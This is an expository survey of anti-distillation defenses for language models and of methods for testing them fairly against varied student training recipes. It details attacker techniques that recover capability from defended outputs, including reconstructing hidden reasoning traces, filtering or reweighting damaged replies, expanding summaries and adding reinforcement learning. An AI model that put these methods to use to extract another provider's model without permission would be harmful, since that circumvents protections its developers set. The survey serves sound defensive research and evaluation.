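# Testing Anti-Distillation Defenses for Language Models Against Different Student Training Recipes

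## Learning from a model's text, and what it means to prevent it

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI developers routinely distill their own models, usually to get smaller and cheaper versions for their customers. But anyone who can send questions to a commercial model can also keep the answers and train a student on them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed a series of anti-distillation defenses, which alter the teacher's text so that a student learns less from it. Most of them first tested their defense on one student model, trained in one fixed way. Attackers can train however they like, so a good result in that test may not hold against them.

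### From stored answers to a trained student

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In older distillation, the student often trained on all of these probabilities, as the think tank LawAI explains in a commentary. Even the probabilities of the wrong tokens help, because they show which tokens resemble one another, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* Many providers have since restricted access to these probabilities for fear of extraction, which leaves outsiders with only the text.

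Distillation from text begins with prompts, such as mathematics problems, coding tasks or legal questions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that an attacker can target particular skills by choosing the kinds of prompts and the number of each. The attacker sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the reply, building a file of pairs that each contain a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$.

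Then comes fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already exists. The training program gives the student the prompt and the first part of a stored answer, reads off the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote next, and adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. It does so for every position in every answer. In symbols, fine-tuning lowers the loss

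$$\ell(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the student's current weights $\theta$. If the student already gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6, and the correction is stronger.

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Training moves the student toward whatever the teacher wrote, and moves it most at the tokens to which the student had given a low probability. A provider who can change some of the tokens can therefore change what the student learns, which makes a defense possible.

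### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Suppose a question asks how long a 90-litre tank, draining at 6 litres a minute, takes to go from full to a third full. If the stored reply is just "10 minutes", the student has two or three tokens to learn from, and it can learn to produce them without getting better at such problems. If the reply also contains the working (a third of 90 is 30, so 60 litres must drain, and 60 divided by 6 is 10), the student has to predict every intermediate step. It learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer, which is how Libon and colleagues explain the value of traces.

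In work behind its November 2026 report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI trained students on either exact traces or only high-level summaries for coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the students with exact traces performed better. OpenAI measured this after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers to a question and the training program reinforces the correct ones.

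OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces, so that result matters to them. The result also depends on what the attacker does with the summaries. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used a weak model to expand the summaries into full-length reasoning, then trained students on the expanded text. After reinforcement learning, these students improved about as much as students trained on the real traces.

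### Two promises about one text

An anti-distillation defense is meant to alter a model's outputs so that they become much less useful as training data but stay nearly as useful to customers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it was working on safeguards that make outputs less effective for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Watermarks help a provider detect afterwards that a student was trained on its text, and rate limits and account bans restrict how much text an attacker can collect. These tools are not meant to make an answer less useful for training once the attacker has it.

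The two promises conflict because customers and attackers read the same text. Javaheri and colleagues note that a researcher may request a mathematical proof to use it, while an attacker may request the same proof to train on it, and leaving out steps hurts both. O'Shei objects to withholding the trace because customers pay for those tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong. According to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), the best earlier defenses damaged the teacher's performance so much that they were impractical. There is no agreed figure for how much damage a provider would accept, but Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% relative drop in the teacher's accuracy would probably rule out deployment.

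At least one commercial product already alters its model's outputs. Libon and colleagues report that a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed two such measures. One silently inserts fabricated tool definitions into the model's instructions, and the other summarizes the reasoning the model writes between tool calls.

### The campaigns that providers and governments report

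In its February 2026 post, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an already completed response and write it out step by step. This produces reasoning traces for training even when the original trace is hidden. In a later phase of its campaign, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

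The US government repeated the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo about it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to the three companies Anthropic named, and say distillation is the core of these companies' model development, not a supplement to it.

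The agencies' second recommendation matters most for anti-distillation defenses. They want American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" when the companies suspect a distillation attempt, so that the attacker gains less. Hsiao (2026) stresses in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that providers would do this without telling the user. The agencies also warn that attackers run sophisticated quality checks on what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

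Later that month, OpenAI reported a campaign against its own models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Starting in the first week of July, the operators had manipulated their interactions with the models to extract reasoning that OpenAI hides from users.

All of these accounts come from American companies and agencies, and the accused dispute them. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory's allegations on September 9, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Johnson (2026) observes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the campaign against it to Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release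 that model until September 2025. Testing a defense does not require settling who is to blame. The reports are useful for the conduct they describe, very little of which resembles that of the attacker in a typical research paper.

### The student recipe

Everything that the attacker chooses in turning the teacher's text into a trained student makes up the student recipe. It has four parts:

- **The student model:** its family, its size, and how capable it is before it sees any of the teacher's text.
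- **The treatment of the data:** whether the attacker trains on every reply as it came, or first deletes some, gives some more weight than others, rewrites them, or asks the teacher again.
- **The mix of sources:** whether all the text comes from the defended teacher, or some of it from other teachers or from data that no defense has touched.
- **The training method:** how the fine-tuning adjusts the weights and for how long, and whether anything follows it, such as reinforcement learning.

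A defense's reference recipe is the student training recipe under which researchers first report it. Libon and colleagues cite seven earlier evaluations, all with much the same attacker, who sends each prompt once and fine-tunes a student on every reply without filtering or repairing any. Javaheri and colleagues say that all the earlier work they know of measures the student immediately after distillation and doesn't account for further training.

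The agencies' account of Moonshot AI differs from this in at least two ways. They list teachers from four American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI), and they say Moonshot collected the data for purposes that include reinforcement learning.

### The reported score and the worst case

Write $L(D, r)$ for the score, on some test of ability, of a student that an attacker trains with recipe $r$ on outputs under defense $D$. The researchers who propose a defense report $L(D, r_0)$, where $r_0$ is their reference recipe. A claim that the defense protects the teacher is about a different quantity, the highest score over the set $R$ of all recipes that the attacker can afford:

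$$L(D, r_0) \;\le\; \max_{r \in R} L(D, r).$$

The inequality holds whenever the attacker has the resources to run the reference recipe. This is nearly always true, because that recipe usually requires the fewest resources. The inequality does not show how large the gap is.

In an invented example, a student scores 40% on a mathematics test before it sees any of the teacher's text, and 70% after ordinary training on undefended text. The teacher's text is therefore worth 30 percentage points to the attacker. The provider has two possible defenses, A and B, and tests each against three training recipes.

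| Recipe (all figures invented) | Score under defense A | Score under defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference recipe: train on every reply as it came | 45% | 54% |
| Delete replies that look damaged, then train | 66% | 55% |
| Have another model rewrite each reply, then train | 58% | 57% |
| Highest of the three | 66% | 57% |

Defense A looks far better on the reference recipe, where it leaves the attacker 5 of the 30 points and defense B leaves 14. But the replies that A spoils are easy to spot, and an attacker who throws them out gets 26 points. The best of the three recipes gets 17 points against B. A provider who looked only at the first row would choose A, even though B holds up better against the best recipe.

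Even the last row is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the attacker may know a fourth recipe. Testing more recipes can raise the bound, but no finite number of tests can guarantee that the defense works against every recipe. A raw score can also make a defense look weaker than it is. Some recipes, such as reinforcement learning or training on text from a second teacher, improve a student whether or not the first teacher's text is useful, so a high $L(D, r)$ counts against the defense only if the same recipe does worse without the defended outputs.

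The maximum also depends on the attacker's limits. Libon and colleagues separate the query budget, which is the number of calls to the teacher, from the data budget, which is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has. An attacker with more calls than prompts can ask again when the first reply is bad, while one with fewer calls has to choose which prompts to send. The provider's interface matters too, such as whether it lets a caller write the opening words of the model's reply. Libon and colleagues put no limit on what the attacker does on its own machines, including filtering and training, because the provider controls only access. This assumption is generous to the attacker when the student is very large, because each training run costs a lot of money, though a laboratory could test its recipes on a small student and pay for only one large run.

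A defense that stops the ordinary recipe but fails in the worst case may still be worth having against a casual copier. The history of neighboring fields, however, supports holding defenses to the worst-case standard. Libon and colleagues point to defenses against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), protections for artists' images, and defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). In each case, researchers tested the defense on a fixed attacker, and attackers who adapted to it later broke it.

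Javaheri and colleagues presume that a company accused of distillation would use every resource at hand to train the best possible model. In their experiments, distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, so such an attacker would have good reason to depart from the reference recipe. Nobody outside these companies knows what their recipes are. Training a modern model often takes several stages, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that this makes it hard to tell how much any one distilled model contributed to the result. The tester therefore has to decide which recipes belong in $R$ without having seen the one an attacker would use.

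## How the main defenses work and which student each was first tested on

Defenders, unlike the companies accused of distillation, have published the student recipes they tested. This section describes those recipes along with how each defense works, because most defenses are designed around a guess about how the student will train.

A provider can alter how the model picks each token, change the model itself, or edit the finished reasoning trace. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) takes the first approach. Later papers use it as their main baseline, and several copy its test setup.

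### Antidistillation sampling step by step

The provider cannot know which student an attacker will train, so *Antidistillation Sampling* (ADS; Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model, the proxy student, in its place. At every position in an answer, ADS estimates how much training on each possible next token would harm the proxy, then makes the harmful tokens more likely.

The provider first measures the skill it wants to protect. Savani and colleagues set aside 30% of their training questions, had the teacher write reasoning traces for them, and computed the proxy's loss on those traces, $\ell(\theta_P)$, where $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's weights. A low loss means the proxy predicts good reasoning well. The gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises this loss fastest. The provider computes it once and stores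 it.

Next, suppose the proxy trains on a single token $v$ that follows the text $x_{1:t}$. One step of ordinary fine-tuning, with a small step size $\eta$, moves the weights in the direction that makes $v$ more likely. The harm is the resulting change in the loss:

$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\, \nabla \log p(v \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P) \;\approx\; \eta\, \big\langle g,\ \nabla \log p(v \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P) \big\rangle.$$

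The inner product on the right is positive when learning $v$ pushes the weights toward a higher loss. Computing it directly would take a separate gradient for every vocabulary token at every position, which is far too slow.

Savani and colleagues avoid this by reading the inner product the other way round. It also equals the rate at which $\log p(v)$ changes when the weights move along $g$. So the provider keeps two copies of the proxy. One has moved a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$, which makes it slightly worse at the skill, and the other has moved the same distance in the opposite direction, which makes it slightly better. The estimate compares them:

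$$\widehat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P - \epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}.$$

This is the finite-difference estimate. Running each copy once gives the value for every token in the vocabulary. A token counts as harmful if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the better copy does. The paper's pseudocode uses a slightly cruder version that compares the worse copy with the unchanged proxy. The experiments use $\epsilon = 0.01$, because rounding errors obscure the difference at much smaller values and the approximation becomes inaccurate at much larger ones.

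Finally, ADS adds the estimate to the teacher's own preferences:

$$p_{\text{ADS}}(v) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau} \log p(v \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_T) + \lambda\, \widehat{\Delta}(v)\Big).$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the teacher's weights, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. The defense strength $\lambda$ sets how much weight the harm to the proxy gets relative to the teacher's own token probabilities. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher samples as usual. An invented example with three possible tokens and $\tau = 1$ shows the effect of raising $\lambda$.

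| Token (all figures invented) | Teacher's probability | Estimated harm | Probability at λ = 0.1 | Probability at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, helps the student | 0.6 | −1 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Sensible, harms the student | 0.3999 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Nonsense, harms the student a lot | 0.0001 | 20 | 0.0007 | 0.60 |

At the lower setting, ADS only shifts the balance between two sensible tokens, but at the higher one, it makes a token that the teacher would almost never write the most likely choice. The paper's example traces follow this pattern. At a setting where the teacher answers 82% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, the trace reads almost normally, apart from a slip and a few stray words. At 71% accuracy, one trace opens with a run of unrelated words, including "fiber" repeated several times, and then solves the problem. At 28% accuracy, most of the text is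 gibberish.

The tradeoff between teacher and student accuracy is much better at mild settings. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy did not hurt the student. As a control, Savani and colleagues shuffled the harm estimates and flipped their signs at random, which disturbs the text about as much but destroys the information in the gradient. They conclude from this that the gradient matters. ADS requires two runs of the proxy for each token, which roughly doubles the computation when the proxy is half the teacher's size.

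The derivation assumes a student that starts from the proxy's weights, takes one small step of ordinary fine-tuning, and counts every token equally. Savani and colleagues did check that the harm carries over to a student from another model family. The derivation does not cover a student that discards some traces or trains on them differently.

### Other ways to change what the teacher writes

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, looked for a cheaper estimate of how useful a token is to a student. They reason that a student has most to learn where the teacher is confident and the student is not. Their defense, Product-of-Experts sampling (PoE), therefore makes such tokens less likely by blending the two models' probabilities:

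$$p_{\text{PoE}}(v) \;\propto\; p(v \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_T)^{1-\gamma}\; p(v \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P)^{\gamma}.$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the defense strength, from 0 (the teacher alone) to 1 (the proxy alone). PoE needs no gradient, and it rarely picks a nonsense token because a token must be plausible under both models. On GSM8K, generation took 1.64 times as long with PoE as without a defense, compared with 2.93 times for ADS. At $\gamma = 0.65$, the proxy has more weight than the teacher in choosing each token, but the teacher's accuracy fell only from 87% to 82%.

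*DOGe* (Defensive Output Generation; Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds the defense into the teacher's weights by fine-tuning only the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The training tries to keep the teacher accurate while pushing its token probabilities as far as possible from those of one or more proxy students, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It pushes them apart only in the reasoning, so the final answer stays intact. Once trained, the new layer adds no computation per token, and a provider can swap it in and out. The defense's strength, set by $\lambda$, is harder to adjust because each new value requires more training. Li and colleagues use $3 \times 10^{-5}$; at $10^{-4}$, the accuracy of both teacher and student fell to near zero.

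PoE moves the teacher's text toward what the proxy would write, while DOGe moves it away. Both papers report that students learn less as a result, which suggests that nobody yet fully understands what makes a text hard to learn from. Li and colleagues offer a theorem that students of the defended teacher will do worse, but it assumes what a provider would want to find out, that whatever is hard for the proxies to learn is also hard for unseen students.

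Style steering does without a proxy. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, build on an earlier finding that distilled models owe much of their improvement to copying the teacher's style. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, one ordinary and one in an unusual style, and average the model's internal activations over each response. The difference between the averages, taken over many pairs, gives a direction $\hat{v}$ that corresponds to the style. While the model writes, the provider adds this direction to the activation $x_t$ at each token:

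$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha\, \lVert x_t \rVert\, \hat{v}.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and scaling by the length of $x_t$ keeps the effect steady over a long answer. Ngo and Chattopadhyay use four styles:

- **Scratchpad:** the model thinks aloud in informal prose.
- **Distractor:** it wanders into an irrelevant problem and comes back.
- **Dead-end:** it starts down a wrong path and then corrects itself.
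- **Jargon:** it writes in dense technical language.

A secret key and the details of each request determine the style, so an attacker who repeats a prompt may get a different style. The provider steers only the requests that a detector flags as malicious, and other customers get the normal text. This avoids the conflict between serving customers and hindering attackers, but only if the detector works. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that it does and do not study its accuracy. This is a demanding assumption, because the traffic in the campaigns that Anthropic reported came from thousands of accounts.

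### Editing the finished trace

The remaining defenses let the teacher write normally and change the text afterwards. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, a second language model rewrites each trace according to an instruction. In the simplest version, the instruction is to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the correct answer. A stronger version searches for a better instruction. One model proposes candidates, the rewriter applies each to 100 GSM8K traces, and three proxy students train on the results. The search keeps the candidate that lowers the students' accuracy most. The best instruction it found was to use an esoteric, formal and densely technical vocabulary.

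With this instruction, a 3-billion-weight student's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. The teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter, which had 120 billion weights to the teacher's 7 billion, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. When the 7-billion-weight model was both teacher and rewriter, the teacher's accuracy stayed almost level and the student still reached 30.2%.

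Much of the fall in the student's accuracy on GSM8K may come from removing the reasoning, which customers would also lose. Allouah and colleagues examined the rewritten GSM8K traces that accompany the paper and found that the median length had dropped from 240 words to 2. Nearly 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer, so a student that trains on them sees little besides the answer. Consistent with this, the same student reached 5.2% after training on final answers alone. The paper found its rewritten traces nearly as good as the originals, but it tested quality on traces from MATH, a set of competition problems. In a further experiment, the researchers asked the teacher to solve the problems in obscure technical language, without a rewriting step. Students learned almost as much from this text as from ordinary traces, so jargon alone does not seem to explain the result.

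PART, which Ding, Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025, aims to keep more of the information. It uses a small model trained to remove the teacher's self-talk and put each intermediate conclusion before the reasoning that leads to it. A person can still follow the argument, but the student no longer trains on the steps in the order the teacher produced them. According to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, PART preserves meaning better than ADS and DOGe but has a limited effect on students.

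*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes TARS, a defense that deletes sentences from a trace instead of rewriting them. *Protecting the Trace*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, calls the method TraceGuard. TARS deletes "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. It finds them using the teacher's attention heads, the parts of the model that draw on earlier text. Some heads repeatedly focus on the same few sentences, and TARS scores each sentence by how much attention it gets through those heads from text several sentences later.

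TARS then deletes up to $k$ sentences. It deletes expressions of doubt first, then plans and self-checks, starting with the most influential sentences of each type. It never deletes the statement of the problem or the final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy cannot change, but customers get worse traces. On MATH, deleting up to ten sentences removed about 22% of the text, and the average rating from a language model that graded the traces fell from 4.62 to 4.05 out of 5. Deleting random sentences hurt students much less, which supports the focus on anchors. But on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, TARS did not hurt students.

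A provider's summary is the most drastic edit because the customer never receives the original reasoning. Hartman and colleagues object that summaries can introduce false statements and hide key steps. Allouah and colleagues tested how well summaries protect against distillation by training a small student on outputs of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As in OpenAI's own comparison, the student learned less from summaries than from full traces, but generally more than from answers alone.

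### The original tests side by side

The table shows the first tests of five of these defenses and the test of commercial summaries. In the model names, "7B" means 7 billion weights. MMLU covers general knowledge, ARC-Challenge covers school science, CommonsenseQA covers everyday reasoning, and DeepMath contains harder mathematics. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

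| Defense | Teacher | Proxy | Students | Data | Student training | Attacker adaptation tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B; also all-Qwen and all-Llama setups | GSM8K, MATH, MMLU | LoRA, 4 epochs | None |
| DOGe | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B; Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B | GSM8K, MATH, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA | Fine-tuning | None |
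| Trace rewriting | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; also gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B; also Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH, MMLU, MMLU-Pro | LoRA, 4 epochs | Paraphrasing; more weight on key steps; answers only |
| TARS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B; Gemma 3 12B | None | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Gemma 3 1B; Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro, DeepMath | Fine-tuning, 3 epochs | Asking four times and keeping one reply, with and without removing repetition |
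| PoE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-3B; also Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K, MATH | LoRA, 3 epochs | More weight on useful traces; two simple filters |
| Commercial summaries, tested by Allouah and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | None | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K, MATH | Fine-tuning | None |

Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested style steering with Gemma 3 12B as the teacher and students from several model families. Allouah and colleagues point out that PART's evaluation did not include a student that gives more weight to the most useful traces.

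Most of the papers tried more than one student, and the three most recent defenses in the table were tested against attackers that adapted in some way. But the tests cover a narrow range. All five defenses share one 7B teacher, which is itself a distilled model, and no student in the table has more than 8 billion weights. Most of the data is mathematics. The students learn from one teacher at a time, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* restricts its claims to that case.

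### What a single recipe can hide

A defense that works against one recipe may be fitted to that recipe. For example, the search for a rewriting instruction keeps the one that most harms three particular proxies after two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. Defense strength can also be fitted to its setting. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the 3B proxy in ADS with a 1.5B model from the same family and left $\lambda$ at 0.052, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. They had to reduce $\lambda$ to 0.027 to bring it back to 82%. A provider would notice this failure because its own model stops working, but it would not see the defense fail because of a change on the attacker's side.

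A weak recipe can also make a defense look strong. On MATH, the student in Allouah and colleagues' experiments scored 9% after training on text from ADS but only 15% after training on undefended text, so the recipe extracted little even without the defense. Settings that seem unrelated to the defense can weaken a recipe. In one MATH experiment, Hartman and colleagues capped traces at 2,048 tokens, which cut off about half of the teacher's undefended traces. An attacker who allowed longer traces could collect more complete solutions from the same teacher.

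Weak students can also hide a defense's effect. Neither ADS nor TARS lowered Llama-3.2-1B's MATH score much, and Hartman and colleagues suspect this is because the score was already very low without a defense.

To avoid testing against a weak recipe, Savani and colleagues searched through training settings on MATH and kept those that gave the student the largest gain. Another recipe could still work better on defended text, because the settings that work best on clean traces may not work best on damaged ones. Allouah and colleagues found a better recipe by giving useful traces more weight, which raised the student's GSM8K score under ADS from 34% to 52%.

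Results from different papers are also hard to compare, even when the defense and the models are the same. The sample traces in the original ADS paper use values of $\lambda$ between about 0.002 and 0.007, and at the top of that range the teacher's accuracy falls to 28%. Allouah and colleagues use 0.052 on GSM8K with the same teacher and proxy, and the teacher still answers 82% of the questions correctly. Hartman and colleagues use 0.08 and get 39%. The papers do not explain the difference. One possible cause is a difference in the scale of the gradient. Summing the proxy's loss over the held-out examples instead of averaging it would multiply $\widehat{\Delta}$ and change the effect of any given $\lambda$. The value of $\lambda$ is therefore not enough to identify an ADS defense without the rest of the setup.

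The student used for comparison can also differ. Li and colleagues define their "original" student in one place as a model distilled from the undefended teacher, and in a figure caption as a model that has not been distilled. A drop from the first shows how much the defense took away from the attacker. The claim is much stronger if the student falls below the second, because the attacker is then worse off than before distillation.

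Defenders still have a good reason to hold the recipe fixed. If two students share the same starting model, questions and training settings, and only the teacher's text differs, then any difference in their scores comes from the defense. If the recipe also changes, it is hard to tell which change mattered. This is why *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* copies the training settings of ADS, and why Allouah and colleagues keep its models and tasks while changing how the student weights its data. Fixed recipes also save money, since every new combination requires another training run.

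Keeping the student's training recipe fixed within each comparison isolates the defense's effect. This doesn't justify testing with only one recipe, because a tester can run a second recipe on defended and undefended text and isolate the effect just as cleanly. When later papers reuse the first recipe to make comparison easy, the field can end up choosing defenses that work well against that particular recipe.

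### The precedent of the nasty teachers

In 2021, *Undistillable*, by Ma, Chen and colleagues, introduced a defense for image classifiers called a nasty teacher. An image classifier gives a probability to every possible label, and a student can learn from all of these probabilities. The nasty teacher was nearly as accurate as an ordinary teacher, but it was trained to make its probabilities for the other labels differ from those of a normal network. Students that imitated it in the standard way did much worse than students of an ordinary teacher. DOGe later applied a similar idea to text.

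Other researchers then changed the student. Kundu and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* (2021), built a "skeptical" student that passes the teacher's signal only to a shallow part of the network, which limits how far the signal can mislead the rest. Jandial and colleagues, in *Distilling the Undistillable* (2022), developed two ways to extract useful information from the misleading probabilities. Both groups' students learned far more from nasty teachers than students trained with the standard recipe. The original measurements were sound for the student tested, but calling the teachers "undistillable" extended the result to all students.

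These attacks do not carry over directly to an attacker who collects text, because their students could see the teacher's probabilities. They are relevant because they repeat a pattern from earlier research on adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several newly published defenses failed against attacks designed with the defense in mind.

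## Setting up a fair measurement

Suppose a student scores 34% on a mathematics test after training on defended text. It may have learned a great deal from the teacher or nothing at all. To tell which, a tester needs to know what the same student would have scored without the teacher, without the defense, and with a teacher that was simply worse. The tester makes these comparisons before changing the training recipe.

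### Four students for comparison

Each comparison student starts from the same model as the student trained on defended text, and takes the same test.

- **The undistilled student** has seen none of the teacher's text. Its score shows where the attacker started.
- **The question-answer student** trains on the questions and their final answers, without any working. Its score shows how much an attacker gains without the teacher's reasoning.
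- **The undefended student** trains on the teacher's normal output. Its score shows how much there was to protect.
- **The temperature-matched student** trains on text from an undefended teacher that the tester has weakened. The tester raises the sampling temperature until this teacher is only as accurate as the defended one.

The question-answer student matters more on some tests than on others. On GSM8K, the Llama-3.2-3B student that Allouah and colleagues used scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers, and 52% to 55% after training on traces from three commercial models. Nearly all of the gain came from the reasoning, so a defense that spoils the reasoning could lower the score by about 50 points. On MATH, training on questions and answers alone raised the same student's score from 1% to 11%, and training on the traces raised it only to between 12% and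 16%. A defense that replaced the reasoning with filler but left the answers correct could lower that score by only one to five points.

The temperature-matched student addresses a different problem, which is that students may learn less from a less accurate teacher simply because it gives more wrong answers. Savani and colleagues used this control for ADS. At a temperature of 1.90, for example, the teacher's accuracy was 69.9%, close to the 70.8% of one ADS setting. With ADS, the student fell below its undistilled score while the teacher still answered about 70% of questions correctly, whereas with temperature alone this didn't happen until the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. Libon and colleagues repeated the comparison and found that when the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40% under ADS and almost not at all under temperature sampling.

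Temperature cannot provide this control for every defense, because trace rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy and no increase in temperature will match that. For defenses that edit finished text, the equivalent control is an edit of similar size that does not aim to harm students. The tests of TARS included such a control, which deleted random sentences. For trace rewriting, a tester could have the same rewriting model produce a plain, faithful version of each trace. Any difference between students trained on the two versions would then come from the instruction to harm students, not from the rewriting model's own abilities.

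### Each recipe needs its own undefended control

Changing the training recipe can raise a student's score for reasons unrelated to the defense. In the invented example below, the attacker adds reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

| Recipe (all figures invented) | No teacher text | Defended text | Undefended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 40% | 52% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60% | 68% | 80% |

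The defense held up equally well under both recipes. Within each row, the attacker keeps 40% of the points that the teacher's text adds, which is 12 of 30 under the first recipe and 8 of 20 under the second. A tester with only one undefended control would compare 68% with 70% and wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning had almost undone the defense.

The first column also has to change with the recipe. Under the second recipe, the right baseline is a student trained with reinforcement learning and none of the teacher's text. If the attacker mixes in text from another teacher, the baseline is a student trained on that other teacher's text alone.

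The same control can also strengthen the case against a defense. Allouah and colleagues' method of giving useful traces more weight raised their student's GSM8K score sharply under ADS but slightly lowered it on undefended text. The method is evidently not a better way to train in general, so the rise must come from avoiding the damage that ADS did. Javaheri and colleagues used the same control in their study of reinforcement learning: they generated traces with and without ADS and trained both sets of students the same way.

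### DistillGuard's two ratios

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine defenses under a single training recipe and proposed two ratios, one to measure the effect on the student and the other to measure the harm to legitimate users.

The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode switched off. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a capable model that already follows instructions well. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 competition mathematics problems, 3,000 Python programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests. Jiang stored the answers and applied every defense to the same stored copies, so chance differences in what the teacher wrote could not affect the comparison. Each student trained for three epochs with LoRA and then took three tests:

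- **MATH-500:** 500 competition problems.
- **HumanEval+:** 164 programming problems.
- **MT-Bench:** 80 multi-turn conversations, which a language model grades from 1 to 10. The grader was the same model as the undistilled student, so it may have favored answers in its own style.

Jiang tested nine defenses, all simpler than ADS or DOGe, which were not tested. Three paraphrase each answer with a second model, at increasing strength $\alpha$. Three poison the data by replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Two cut off every answer, one after 512 tokens and the other after 1,024. The last removes the chain of thought (the written working), leaving only the final answer.

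For each test, the two ratios are

$$\text{score retained} = \frac{\text{student's score, defended}}{\text{student's score, undefended}}, \qquad \text{cost to users} = 1 - \frac{\text{teacher's score, defended}}{\text{teacher's score, undefended}}.$$

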